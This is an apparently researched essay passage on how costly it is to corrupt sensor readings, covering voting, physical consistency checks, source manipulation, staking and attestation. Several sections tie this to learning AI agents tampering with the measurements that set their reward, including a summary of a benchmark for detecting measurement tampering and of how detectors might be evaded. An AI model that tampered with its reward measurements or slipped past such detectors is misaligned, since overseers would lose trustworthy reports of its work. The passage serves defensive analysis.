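An attacker who wants a robot to stop working may need only a stray magnet or a blurred lens, because any wrong reading will do. Making the robot report a completed job requires a particular false reading, which can take weeks of study. In *PhantomTac*, a magnet not adapted to the sensor misled models from both manufacturers, but producing a particular force reading required research on each model. Newer lidars widen this gap in difficulty because they make it harder to create a chosen false object, while attackers can still make real objects disappear from the readings.

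### The missing measurement of reward

None of the studies in the table measured how a false reading changed a learning agent's reward. The robot arm in *PhantomTac* followed a fixed control program, and RoboSpoof tested models that had already been trained. In the carton experiment, though, the sensor reported a stable grip just before the arm dropped the carton, so a reward based on that reading would have counted a failed attempt as a success.

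*Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) considers a case closer to a reward check, in which a robot proves it has finished a task by sending an image of the final scene. An attacker needs to forge only that image. Forging the video from every camera in real time would be impractical, according to the paper, and checking all the live video would be too expensive for the operator of a large warehouse. If the final image also determined the reward, each forged image would reinforce whatever the robot had just done.

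Majadas and colleagues showed in simulated mazes how false rewards affect learning, but their attacker changed the reward directly, without having to fool a sensor. To connect the two kinds of evidence, someone would have to corrupt a real sensor while a robot learns from it, and record both the full cost and the change in the robot's behaviour.

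## Redundant sensors and cross-checks

Adding a sensor raises the cost of corrupting a reading only if the attacker then has to corrupt more sensors, or sensors that cost more to corrupt. Suppose a tank has three thermometers that would cost an attacker $100, $2,000 and $50,000 to corrupt, and software combines their readings into one temperature. These prices, like the others in this section, are invented.

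If the software averages the three readings and checks nothing else, the attacker can corrupt just one thermometer, for $100, because raising its reading by 15°C raises the average by 5°C. If the software takes the median (the middle reading), one false reading can't move the result outside the range of the two uncorrupted ones, so the attacker has to corrupt the two thermometers that are cheapest to corrupt, for $2,100.

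If a single $300 intervention misled all three thermometers by the same amount, it would corrupt both the average and the median. But if the system used the average, an attacker would still spend $100 to corrupt one thermometer instead.

| How the software gets the temperature | Cost to corrupt | Cost with the $300 common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with no checks | $100 | $100 |
| Median | $2,100 | $300 |
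| The most expensive thermometer alone | $50,000 | $300 |
| Only if all three agree | $52,100 | $300 |

The median of three thermometers costs far less to corrupt than the best thermometer alone, because an attacker who corrupts the two cheap ones controls the median. An owner with one very good sensor may do better to use that sensor's reading and keep the others only to raise an alarm.

Requiring all three thermometers to agree makes it expensive to fake a temperature, but an attacker who only wants to stop the process can spend $100 to make them disagree. Ordinary faults can also stop the process. If each thermometer works 99 percent of the time and they fail independently, all three work only 97 percent of the time.

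### When another sensor adds little

The table follows from one rule. The cost to corrupt is

*C* = min *c*(*A*), taken over every set *A* of sensors that is enough to change the result,

where *c*(*A*) is the cheapest way to mislead all the sensors in that set. That may be a separate attack on each sensor or a shared route, such as the cable that carries all their readings. Adding up the costs of all the sensors gives the right answer only when the attacker needs every one of them and has no shared route.

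Adding sensors can lower the cost of an attack. If the tank's owner adds two thermometers that cost $50 each to corrupt and takes the median of all five, the attacker needs three false readings. The three cheapest thermometers to corrupt cost $50, $50 and $100, so the total falls from $2,100 to $200.

Copies of a good sensor may also add little to the cost of an attack. Suppose that of the $2,000 needed to corrupt the thermometer, $1,900 goes into developing the attack and $100 into each use. With two more thermometers of the same model, the attacker again needs three false readings but pays the $1,900 only once. The total is $2,200, which is $100 more than before. If each extra thermometer had needed a separate $2,000 attack, the total would have been $4,100.

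The median is also somewhat less accurate than the average when nobody is tampering. If the three thermometers have independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the median's typical error is about 16 percent larger than the average's.

### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

Control theorists usually count corrupted sensors rather than estimate how hard each one is to corrupt. If a quantity stays fixed and honest sensors measure it exactly, 2*s* + 1 sensors are enough to find the true value when at most *s* are corrupt, because at least *s* + 1 honest sensors agree and outnumber the corrupt ones. With only 2*s* sensors, the readings can split evenly, and it is then impossible to tell from them which half is honest. The majority vote in Everitt and colleagues' model, which needed reports from more than 2*q* states, uses the same arithmetic.

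Detecting a false reading takes fewer sensors than correcting it. As long as one sensor is uncorrupted, any false reading disagrees with it, so three thermometers let the owner correct one false reading or detect two.

Most machines change over time, and their sensors measure different things. Engineers describe such a machine by its state, the list of quantities that determine what it does next, such as the position and speed of each moving part. In the simplest version,

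*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) and *y*(*t*) = *Hx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*).

The state is *x*, and *y* is the list of sensor readings. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and *H* describes how each sensor responds to it. The attacker adds *e*, which is zero for every honest sensor and can be any size for the others. A system is observable if its honest readings over time are enough to work out the state.

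Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove that a cyber-physical system tolerates *s* corrupted sensors exactly when any two different starting states produce different readings on more than 2*s* sensors. If two states produce different readings on only 2*s* sensors, an attacker who controls half of those sensors can make the readings fit both states equally well. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, give a more intuitive form of the condition: the system must stay observable after any 2*s* sensors are removed.

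How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate depends on what the sensors measure as well as how many there are. Lee and colleagues simulate a machine with three rotating masses in a row, joined by springy shafts. Three sensors measure the angle of each mass, and two measure the difference in angle between neighbours. If all five measured one fixed quantity, its value could be recovered with two of them corrupted, but this machine tolerates only one corruption. To tolerate one, the machine's state must be recoverable after any two sensors are removed, and to tolerate two, after any four are removed. The difference sensors don't respond when all three masses turn together, so at least one angle sensor is needed to recover the overall angle. Removing any two sensors leaves at least one angle sensor, but removing four could take away all three. In the simulation, an attacker corrupted one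 angle sensor after two seconds, and the software still tracked the machine's true state closely.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems of this kind tolerate the largest possible number of corruptions, just under half the sensors. "Almost all" here covers systems whose matrices contain numbers picked at random. Designed machines are often exceptions, because some of their sensors, like the difference sensors, don't measure part of the state at all. For nonlinear systems, *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) gives a sufficient condition for tolerating corruption, and this condition also requires fewer than half the sensors to be corrupted.

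Fawzi and colleagues show that, for a system with *n* state variables, the number of corruptions the system can tolerate stops growing after *n* rounds of readings. Further readings can average out noise, but they don't show which group of sensors is uncorrupted.

Changing how the machine moves sometimes helps more than adding sensors. Fawzi and colleagues consider a machine with a local controller, wired directly to uncorrupted sensors, and a remote supervisor that receives the same readings over a vulnerable network. Under fairly general conditions, engineers can tune the local controller so that the supervisor tolerates the maximum number of corrupted links, with almost no restriction on how the machine behaves. This doesn't protect a machine whose sensors are themselves corrupted, because the local controller relies on them.

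These theorems take *s* as given and let the attacker choose any values on up to *s* sensors. They also assume that the attacker keeps the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that capturing a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. The theorems don't show that an attacker will stop at *s*, so a system that tolerates one corrupted sensor offers little protection if corrupting a second costs $100.

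### Checking readings against a physical model

Sensors that measure different things can still check one another if a physical law connects them. Zhang and colleagues propose such a check for robots, comparing the touch reading with the current in the gripper motor. Power companies have long done this on a larger scale. Their software finds the state of the network that best fits all the meter readings, then calculates what each meter should read in that state. It raises an alarm if the differences between the actual and calculated readings, known as residuals, are larger than ordinary measurement error would explain.

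A higher alarm threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more tampering. For example, if a water pipe splits into two branches and each of the three pipes has a meter, the inflow should equal the sum of the two outflows. If each meter has a random error of about 1 litre a minute, the apparent imbalance varies by about 1.7 litres a minute even without tampering. The table assumes one check a minute and independent, normally distributed errors.

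| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Chance of catching one reading that is 3 litres off |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 litres a minute | About 4 a day | 10% |
| 6.9 litres a minute | About 1 every 11 days | 1% |

Neither threshold does much to stop an attacker who needs only one false reading. But an error of 3 litres that lasted all day would trigger about 147 alarms at the lower threshold and 17 at the higher one, so an operator who counts alarms would soon notice. A physical check therefore adds more to the cost of a lasting false reading than a brief one.

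False alarms also cost about $21,000 a year at the lower threshold and about $500 at the higher one, if a technician spends 15 minutes investigating each at $60 an hour. An owner who ignores alarms to save that money loses most of the protection.

The check is only as accurate as the model it uses. If the plant adds a third branch, the software will report missing water until somebody updates the model. A small leak, a worn meter and a tampered one can all produce the same imbalance. If the software responds to an alarm by discarding the suspicious reading, every false alarm removes untampered data from the estimate.

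Some falsifications are too small to detect. Lee and colleagues prove that if noise stays within known limits and few enough sensors are corrupt, their software's error stays within a known limit proportional to the noise. An attacker can therefore always hide a falsification of roughly that size. This may not matter for a machine that needs only approximate control, but it could matter for a learning agent, because training can reward a small false gain thousands of times.

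### How many sensors have to lie together

A physical check tests whether meter readings fit a possible state of a power network, so it can't detect false readings that together describe a possible state. Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson measure this weakness in *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks* by giving each meter a security index. A meter's index is the smallest number of meters, including that one, that an attacker has to corrupt together to change its reading without making an alarm more likely.

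Their small example is a network with four junctions and five power-flow meters, whose indices are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 2. The meter with an index of 1 is the only source of information about one junction, so its reading can't be checked against any other. Engineers already had a way to find such meters. The weakness of one of the meters with an index of 2 is less obvious, because the software's estimate of that flow draws on four of the five meters. The estimate looks well checked, but an attacker needs to corrupt only two meters.

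Sandberg and colleagues then examined a standard test network with 14 junctions and 54 measurements, more measurements than a real network of that size would normally have. The extra measurements forced an attacker to make larger changes in total, but not necessarily to corrupt more meters. Larger changes carry some risk for the attacker. The software uses a linear approximation of how flows respond to the network's state, and a big enough change can push the readings outside the range where the approximation holds, which may set off an alarm.

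Lee and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole machine and look for the smallest number of corrupted sensors that can go undetected anywhere in it. For the machine with three rotating masses, that number is 3.

Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues (2014) prove in *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* that computing the index is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They also give a fast, exact method for networks with meters at every junction and on every line. A robot with six sensors has only 64 possible combinations of sensors, so its owner can try them all.

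### From a count to a price

To turn a security index into a cost, replace the number of sensors with the sum of what they cost to corrupt:

*C*ₖ = min Σ *c*ᵢ, taken over every set of sensors that can change reading *k* without raising the risk of an alarm.

The ranking can then reverse. Suppose reading A has an index of 2, and the sensors in the only suitable pair cost $200 and $40,000 to corrupt. Reading B has an index of 3, and its three sensors cost $500 each to corrupt. Reading B looks safer because its index is higher, but corrupting it costs $1,500, compared with $40,200 for reading A.

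The sum also has to account for sensors that send their readings through the same equipment. In power networks, a unit at each substation collects readings from several meters and sends them to the control centre. In *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, Dán and Sandberg therefore group the meters by unit and count the attacker's cost once per group, however many readings in the group change. Every group has the same cost in their model, but an owner could price each one separately. If the three sensors behind reading B all report through one cabinet that costs $600 to open, reading B costs $600 to corrupt rather than $1,500.

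The same calculation can show where to spend money on protection. Dán and Sandberg explain that an operator can rule out undetectable attacks by protecting as many well-chosen measurements as the network has state variables. In the 14-junction network, that means 13 of the 54 measurements. If protecting a substation unit protects all its meters, the operator typically needs to protect far fewer units than that.

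Dán and Sandberg propose two goals for an operator who can't afford complete protection: raising the cost of the cheapest attack, or raising the average cost of an attack across all measurements. Only the first goal helps against an attacker willing to falsify any reading, because that attacker will pick the cheapest one. The second is more useful against an attacker who wants to change one particular reading that the operator can't predict.

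The protection in the model is encryption, which guards the readings on their way to the control centre but wouldn't help against somebody who changes what the meter measures.

### Twelve robots and four attackers

In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of voting with 12 small physical robots. The arena held a red, a green and a blue landmark, and a printed tag marked the red one as valuable. The robots had to find the valuable landmark and agree on its colour so that a blockchain could use the answer. Their cheap cameras gave colour readings that varied with lighting and calibration.

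Each robot reported what it saw to others within about 15 centimetres and deposited some of its reputation tokens with each report. The group waited until the deposits behind a proposed answer passed two-thirds of the maximum, then voted to accept or reject it, with votes weighted by deposit.

If the threshold were higher, attackers with less than a third of the tokens could block every decision by staying silent. If it were lower, they could supply most of the deposits behind a false answer and win the vote. The system therefore tolerates attackers with at most a third of the tokens, whereas a simple median still works when just under half the sensors are corrupted. The robots also have to agree over an unreliable network, with no trusted computer to collect their readings.

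The team ran 200 trials with the real robots, 160 of them with one to four attackers. In some trials the attackers reported the wrong landmark as valuable, refused to vote, or did both. In others they blocked the honest robots' view and shone blue lights at their cameras. The group rejected every proposal that began with an attacker's report. It also rejected two proposals that arose from noisy readings of the red landmark, which the team attributes to accidental faults.

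The experiment shows how many corrupted robots the group can tolerate, but not how much it would cost to corrupt one. If the cost were $500 per robot, an attacker would have to spend at least $2,500 to corrupt five of the 12 and exceed the guaranteed limit. But the robots were all the same model, so a single software flaw might let an attacker corrupt all of them for less. Pacheco and colleagues want a working system to include robots from several owners, partly to avoid shared biases in design, manufacture and programming. That would also make it harder for an attacker to find a flaw the robots all share.

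After each decision, robots that disagreed with the majority lose their deposits to those that agreed. In normal use, this gradually takes influence away from faulty and hostile robots. The same rule would penalize honest robots if attackers won a vote, since the honest ones would then be in the minority.

### Looking for traces of failed tampering

The methods so far need a person to specify how the readings should relate to one another. The research organisation Redwood Research tried to have an AI model learn this from data. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four collections of text examples, each with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. The task is to tell, when every measurement is positive, whether the outcome is real or something has tampered with all the measurements.

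In the simplest collection, a short program starts with a diamond object in a vault. Other code then adds, removes or swaps objects. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. In a tampered example, the diamond is gone, but a rock passes the hardness test and altered code reports the right shine and description.

The detector gets some trusted examples, which are simple enough that the measurements are always right. It also gets a larger untrusted set that includes some unlabeled cases of tampering. This imitates the situation of a developer who understands what an AI system does early in training but stops being able to follow it as the system improves.

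The most successful methods depend on some tampering attempts failing. If an AI system hacks only one of two cameras, the footage won't match. In the diamond collection, 15 percent of the untrusted examples had measurements that disagreed. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a small classifier, or probe, on the model's internal representations to distinguish the trusted examples from those with disagreeing measurements. They hoped the probe would also recognise successful tampering, where all the measurements agree.

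The researchers compared this with several other methods. One probe looked for anything unusual about untrusted examples in which every measurement was positive. Another used representations from which the researchers had removed information about whether all the measurements were positive. Exclusion fine-tuning left some untrusted examples out of part of the model's training, so that the model would be less likely to learn to predict successful tampering. The baselines were models trained only to predict the measurements, using either the trusted set alone or all the data.

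The detection score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table also shows, on the same scale, how well the underlying models predicted individual measurements, which is easier than detecting tampering.

| Collection | Measurements | Score for predicting them | Detection results |
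|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three checks on the vault | 0.97 | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | Three audits of an AI's profits | 0.92 | All three probes beat the baselines; exclusion fine-tuning did poorly |
| Text properties | Three questions about an edited text | 0.84 | Two probes beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | Test results for a program | 0.77 | The baselines did best |

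Detection worked worst where the model was worst at predicting the measurements, which makes sense if the probe can use only what the model has learned. The last two collections also contain no cases in which failed tampering leaves strong evidence. On the generated stories, some baselines scored well below 0.5, so they ranked fake successes above real ones more often than not.

Roger and colleagues also trained detectors on the true answers to see what was achievable. On the generated stories, no other method came close to the performance of these detectors. For the diamond collection, four methods came close according to the paper's summary table, but none did according to its results section.

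The largest model in these 2023 experiments had 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Newer models might represent the true outcome more clearly, so the results may understate what is now possible. A limited search of research preprints found no follow-up from 2025 or 2026.

The approach has two weaknesses that a more capable model would not fix. First, the researchers added the tampering to the examples, so the data included no agent trying to avoid detection. Second, an agent that loses reward whenever the detector flags tampering could learn to tamper in ways the detector misses.

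The other weakness is that failed tampering doesn't always leave a recognisable trace. If a dummy parcel is too light, the warehouse scale rejects it, but the record looks the same as it would for an honest mistake. Catching a dummy of the right weight would take a sensor that responds to some other property of the box's contents.

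## Changing the thing measured instead of the sensor

Source manipulation changes what the sensors measure, or the conditions around them, without tampering with the sensors themselves. If somebody warms the air around three thermometers by 4°C, taking the median or a majority vote doesn't help, because all three accurately measure the warmed air. Adding seven more thermometers in the same spot wouldn't raise the attacker's costs.

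Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) describes officials in two Chinese provinces who used mist cannons, which spray fine water droplets to settle dust, near air-quality monitors. The instruments correctly measured air that the mist had cleaned. Officials at one site received warnings and demerit points that would affect their promotions, and the water truck driver lost their job, whereas the Xi'an officials who obstructed an air sampler went to prison for more than a year. Because mist cannons are designed to settle dust, intent is probably harder to prove, which lowers the expected penalty. A national regulation in force since January 2026 prohibits companies from interfering with sampling conditions as well as from damaging instruments, according to Envirotech Online's *How China's 2026 environmental monitoring rules are changing the procurement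 of instrumentation* (2026). The regulation also requires video surveillance at some monitoring points, which can record manipulation that the instrument can't detect.

Source manipulation takes the least effort when one act affects every sensor. Two Colorado farmers who wanted payments from crop insurance that covers low rainfall had to interfere with rain gauges one at a time. They covered some gauges, which is source manipulation, and cut the wires on others, which is sensor tampering. Any gauge they missed would have recorded the rain. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado reports in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* that they agreed to pay more than $6.5 million and received prison terms of two and six months. By contrast, a landowner who changes the condition of a whole field affects every sensor in it at once.

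### A landowner who dries the soil

Carbon credit markets pay landowners for storing carbon in soil. One cheap way to measure the carbon is to record how the soil reflects light at many wavelengths and have a computer model estimate the carbon from that spectrum. Water also changes the spectrum, and most of these models estimate more carbon when the soil is dry. A landowner who dries the site before the measurement can therefore get paid for more carbon than the soil holds.

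Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, ask when a buyer who sees only the models' estimates can detect this. They treat each model as a sensor and describe its reading as

*Y*ᵢ = *θ* + *α*ᵢ*s* + *ε*ᵢ.

*Y*ᵢ is model *i*'s reading of the carbon content, in grams per kilogram of soil, and *θ* is the true content. The strength of the manipulation is *s*, which is zero for an honest landowner. The sensitivity *α*ᵢ is how much model *i*'s reading rises for each unit of *s*. The random error *ε*ᵢ averages zero and has a known typical size *σ*ᵢ. The landowner chooses one value of *s* for all the models, so their responses to it can differ only if their sensitivities differ.

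Suppose a site holds 20 grams of carbon per kilogram and the landowner applies a manipulation of strength 4. Two sensors with no random error would give the following readings.

| Site | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, true value 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Honest, true value 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Manipulated, true value 20, sensitivities 1 and 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Manipulated, true value 20, sensitivities 1 and 0.5 | 24 | 22 |

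When both sensitivities are 1, the manipulated site gives exactly the same readings as an honest site with more carbon, so no calculation on those readings can distinguish the two. When the sensitivities are 1 and 0.5, the buyer has two equations, *θ* + *s* = 24 and *θ* + 0.5*s* = 22. Subtracting gives 0.5*s* = 2, so *s* = 4 and *θ* = 20. Averaging the two readings would have credited the landowner with 23.

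With more sensors and random errors, the equations have no exact solution. Song and colleagues instead choose the values of *θ* and *s* that make

Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *θ* − *α*ᵢ*s*)² / *σ*ᵢ²

as small as possible. This is weighted least squares, a standard method that gives more weight to more accurate sensors. Because it estimates the carbon and the manipulation together, the result is a joint estimate.

Unequal sensitivities also raise the cost of corrupting the reading. The landowner in the last row can no longer collect the full payment just by drying the soil. To make the site pass as an honest one with 24 grams, the landowner would also have to pay for a way to raise the second reading by 2 without changing the first.

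### When a penalty can work

Song and colleagues prove that a penalty can make honesty the landowner's best choice if and only if the sensitivities are not all equal, which they call the sensor diversity condition. If it holds, the buyer pays for the estimated *θ* and charges a penalty that grows with the estimated *s*. Manipulating the site doesn't raise the estimated *θ* on average, but it does raise the expected penalty.

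But if the sensitivities are equal, a manipulated site with a true value of 20 gets the same payment as an honest site with 24. Manipulation therefore never lowers the landowner's payment, as long as the buyer pays honest landowners at least as much for 24 as for 20. The buyer could deter manipulation by fining everyone with a high reading, but would then no longer be paying for carbon.

This half of the theorem covers only payment rules that depend solely on the reports. A buyer who sends an inspector, or buries a moisture probe that the landowner can't reach, has other information, so the result need not apply. The same reasoning suggests that the ideal extra sensor would respond strongly to the manipulation and not at all to the carbon.

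Mist cannons are a rough real-world example of unequal responses. Sixth Tone, citing China Daily, reports that engineers estimate the cannons reduce coarse particles in the air by 20 percent and fine particles by 5 percent. A station that normally read 100 for coarse particles and 50 for fine ones would read 80 and 47.5 after spraying. But the ratio of coarse to fine particles also changes with the weather, so the shift would be weaker evidence of manipulation than a disagreement between two instruments measuring the same quantity. Comparing a thermometer with another several kilometres away has the same drawback, because the manipulation doesn't affect the distant thermometer but the two also measure different air.

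### Proving where something is

A buyer can catch a manipulated source only if the manipulation leaves a distinctive pattern, according to *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025). The paper is about networks in which independent owners are paid to provide physical services, such as internet bandwidth or weather readings. One party, the source, knows a fact about itself and can influence what the observers see.

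Milionis and colleagues prove that payments can make truthful reporting strictly the best choice for everyone, given that the others are truthful, exactly when a condition called source identifiability holds. The condition is that no pattern of observations is possible under two different truths. If *L*ₓ is the set of patterns the source can produce when the truth is *x*, then *L*ₓ and *L*ᵧ must have no patterns in common whenever *x* and *y* differ.

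Their main example is a computer that has to prove its location. Observers send it messages and infer its distance from how long it takes to answer. The computer can delay its answers to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer, because it can't make the signal travel faster. Suppose two observers stand at 0 and 10 kilometres along a road and the computer is at 4, so its distances from them are 4 and 6. To pass as being at 5, it would have to shorten the second distance to 5, which it can't do. A computer at 12 kilometres, beyond both observers, can pass as being at 15 by stretching its distances from 12 and 2 to 15 and 5. On a map, the observers must therefore surround every place where the computer might be.

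The proof by Milionis and colleagues covers signals with a discrete set of possible values. They remarked that it could be extended to continuous signals, and Song and colleagues did so for readings with normally distributed errors. In both versions, the condition rules out only an exact match between two patterns. A buyer may therefore satisfy it with patterns that are almost identical and have little chance of catching anybody.

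### What the buyer has to know

The joint estimate needs accurate sensitivities. If ageing reduces the two sensors' sensitivities by a fifth, from 1 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.4, the sensors at the manipulated site read 23.2 and 21.6. A buyer who still uses the old sensitivities gets too low a value for *s*, 3.2, but the correct *θ*, 20. If only the second sensor ages, the readings are 24 and 21.6 and the buyer gets *θ* = 19.2, so uneven ageing biases the payment. Song and colleagues recommend remeasuring the sensitivities periodically on trusted reference soil, because a landowner who supplied the soil could influence the result.

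The buyer also has to know which manipulations are possible. Suppose one intervention raises two sensors' readings by 1 and 0.5 per unit, and another raises them by 0.5 and 1. Either one alone would be detectable, but one unit of each raises both readings by 1.5, just as more carbon would. Ruling out *k* kinds of manipulation takes at least *k* + 1 sensors, with responses different enough that no combination of manipulations looks like a real increase in carbon. Song and colleagues calibrated one kind, so a landowner who found another that changed all the models' estimates about equally would face almost no risk of detection.

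Finally, whoever runs each model has to report its output truthfully. Song and colleagues use peer prediction, which pays each reporter according to how well its report predicts another reporter's. If the landowner is honest and the other reporters are truthful, a reporter does best by telling the truth. But the payments depend only on the differences between reports. If all eight reporters add 5 to their figures, the landowner's credit rises by 5, the estimate of *s* doesn't change, and nobody's payment falls. A smaller group that does this loses some of its payment, but the loss shrinks as the group grows.

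Milionis and colleagues reach a similar limit. If the source colludes with some observers, the remaining observers must be able to identify the truth without them. In a network that anyone can join, the source can register its own observers, so the operator has to check who is joining. Observers who aren't colluding could still settle on a shared false answer, but the paper's scheme prevents this if there is even a small chance that one observer will tell the truth regardless of payment.

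### The soil experiment

Song and colleagues trained eight models on 37,280 real soil spectra from a European survey, each paired with a laboratory carbon measurement. They then altered the spectra to imitate wetter soil and recorded how much each model's carbon estimate changed. On a scale where the most sensitive model scores 1, the sensitivities ranged from 0.004 to 1, so the diversity condition held.

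Song and colleagues simulated the moisture change by darkening the spectra and deepening two bands where water absorbs light, because no open collection has spectra of the same soils both wet and dry. So nobody has shown that the measured sensitivities match what happens when a landowner dries a real field.

In the main test, a simulation drew true carbon values from the survey and generated readings from the formula for *Y*ᵢ, using the measured sensitivities and errors. The table shows results for honest landowners and for a manipulation as large as the true carbon value. Bias is the average overpayment or underpayment. The error columns give the average size of the error, regardless of direction.

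| Way of combining the eight readings | Error, honest | Error, manipulated | Bias, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by accuracy | 24% | 61% | +57% |
| Median | 28% | 61% | +55% |
| Average after removing outliers | 28% | 61% | +56% |
| Joint estimate | 57% | 57% | −1.3% |

Taking the median or removing outliers did almost no better than averaging. The joint estimate removed nearly all the bias, but its error for honest landowners was more than twice as large.

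The two-sensor example shows where the extra error comes from. Suppose the second sensor reads 1 gram too high, so the readings are 24 and 23 grams. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.5, the joint estimate of the carbon is 22 grams, which is off by 2. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.9, the same sensor error gives readings of 24 and 24.6 grams and an estimate of 30, which is off by 10. When Song and colleagues made their eight sensitivities nearly equal, the average error rose above 4,800 percent.

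Accepting more random error to reduce bias makes more sense when the buyer pays for many sites. Averaging over thousands of fields cancels most of the random error but does not reduce a 57 percent bias. For a farmer with one field, an estimate that is typically off by more than half is close to useless.

Song and colleagues also ran the trained models directly on altered spectra, without assuming that the formula holds. They again simulated wetting, which lowers the estimates instead of raising them. As the simulated moisture increased, the weighted average, the plain average and the median went from about 14 percent too high to between 47 and 55 percent too low. The joint estimate stayed between 17 and 26 percent too high. Most of the models overestimate carbon even on unaltered spectra, so the joint estimate does too. This test is better evidence than the main test, which used the same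 formula to create and correct the readings, but it still relies on synthetic moisture.

The model with a sensitivity of 0.004 barely responds to water, but it is also by far the worst at predicting carbon. It explains about 8 percent of the variation between soils, compared with about 50 percent for the best models. Without it, the chance of detecting the largest manipulation falls from 29 to 23 percent, so the method doesn't depend on that one weak model. All eight models read the same spectrum, so a buyer can add diversity cheaply with another program instead of another instrument. But this diversity gives no protection against somebody who tampers with the instrument in a way nobody has calibrated.

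### How large a stake has to be

A buyer who cannot accept the 57 percent error can pay on the weighted average and use the joint estimate only to look for manipulation. The landowner could then gain *G* through manipulation, so they must deposit a stake, *M*, which they forfeit if the estimated *s* passes a threshold.

Some honest landowners will pass the threshold by bad luck. If that happens with probability *a*, an honest landowner expects to lose *aM*. A manipulator passes it with probability *P*, known as the detection power, and expects to lose *PM*. Manipulating therefore adds (*P* − *a*)*M* to the expected loss, and it doesn't pay if that is at least as large as the gain. The smallest sufficient stake is

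*M* = *G* / (*P* − *a*).

Song and colleagues apply this to one hectare with typical carbon, at $15 per tonne of carbon dioxide. An honest landowner earns $4,269 each time the buyer measures the site, and a manipulation equal to 20 percent of the true carbon adds $483. The stake is that gain divided by the difference between the detection power (7.7 percent) and the false-alarm rate (5 percent). Using unrounded figures, it is $17,785, nearly 37 times the gain.

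Larger manipulations are easier to detect. The table gives the stake for manipulations of several sizes. The figures for 10 percent and the dollar amounts for 50 and 100 percent follow from the same formula.

| Manipulation as a share of true carbon | Gain | Detection power | Smallest stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $240 | 6.2% | $19,500 |
| 20% | $483 | 7.7% | $17,785 |
| 50% | $1,210 | 13.7% | $13,900 |
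| 100% | $2,420 | 29.4% | $9,900 |

A stake of $17,785 therefore leaves a 10 percent manipulation slightly profitable. The stake needed to deter a manipulation approaches about $21,300 as the manipulation gets smaller, so a buyer who wants to deter even very small ones has to ask for that much.

At a 5 percent false alarm rate, an honest landowner would lose an average of $889 per measurement, about a fifth of the income from the credits, to prevent a dishonest one from gaining $483. Few landowners would join such a scheme unless the buyer paid them more.

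These figures assume that manipulation costs the landowner nothing. If drying the field costs $200 in fuel and labour, the net gain falls to $283 and the necessary stake to about $10,400. Because the detector is so weak, each dollar added to the cost of manipulation lowers the stake by about $37, so a fence or an unannounced visit could save far more in deposits than it costs.

### A deterrent and not proof of honesty

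Passing the check is only weak evidence that a landowner is honest. Suppose one landowner in ten applies the 20 percent manipulation. About 15 percent of those who trigger the alarm are manipulators, so most of the forfeited stakes come from honest people. Among those who don't trigger it, 9.7 percent are manipulators, compared with 10 percent before the check. If the stake works, it does so by deterring landowners who calculate the odds before deciding whether to manipulate.

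Better detection would help in both respects. Raising the number of reporters from three to twenty increased the chance of detecting a 50 percent manipulation only from 10 to 17 percent. Strongly correlated errors made a larger difference, raising the chance from 14 to 47 percent, because mistakes the models share cancel when the buyer compares the models with one another.

An AI agent with no assets cannot post a stake, but its operator can, which gives the operator a reason to supervise it. Even if forfeiting the stake also reduced the agent's reward, a learning agent would have trouble linking the penalty to manipulation. Manipulation at the 20 percent level would bring extra reward every time and be penalised in only 8 rounds out of 100, compared with 5 out of 100 for honest behaviour. The agent would need roughly 650 rounds of each to distinguish that difference from chance.

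If the agent were rewarded on the joint estimate, drying the soil would bring it no extra reward on average. It could still gain from any other change that moved all the readings by about the same amount. A learning agent could come across such a change by accident, while a landowner would have to think of it.

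## Signed and attested readings

The joint estimate and the median both assume that the software receives the readings the sensors produced. Attestation supports that assumption with cryptographic evidence that a reading came from a particular device running particular software.

### How attestation works

Attestation relies on digital signatures. A device computes a signature from a message and a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the message has changed. For example, the camera above the warehouse bin could sign the images it sends to the computer that awards the robot's points.

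1. The manufacturer puts a private key in a chip inside the camera and signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device.
2. When the camera starts, it measures its software by computing a hash of each program before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.
3. The computer that will check the image, called the verifier, sends the camera a random number, called a challenge.
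4. The chip signs the image together with the camera's settings, the software measurement and the challenge.
5. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, compares the measurement with a list of approved software, and confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent.

The chip combines the hashes into a single value. If *p*ₖ is the hash of the *k*th program and *H* is the hash function, the running value is

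*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *p*ₖ).

A change to any program alters every later value, so the verifier only has to compare the last one.

Without the challenge, an attacker could record one signed image of a correct placement and resend it for a hundred other placements. A camera that can't receive a challenge can sign the time or a counter instead, and the verifier rejects an old time or a repeated count.

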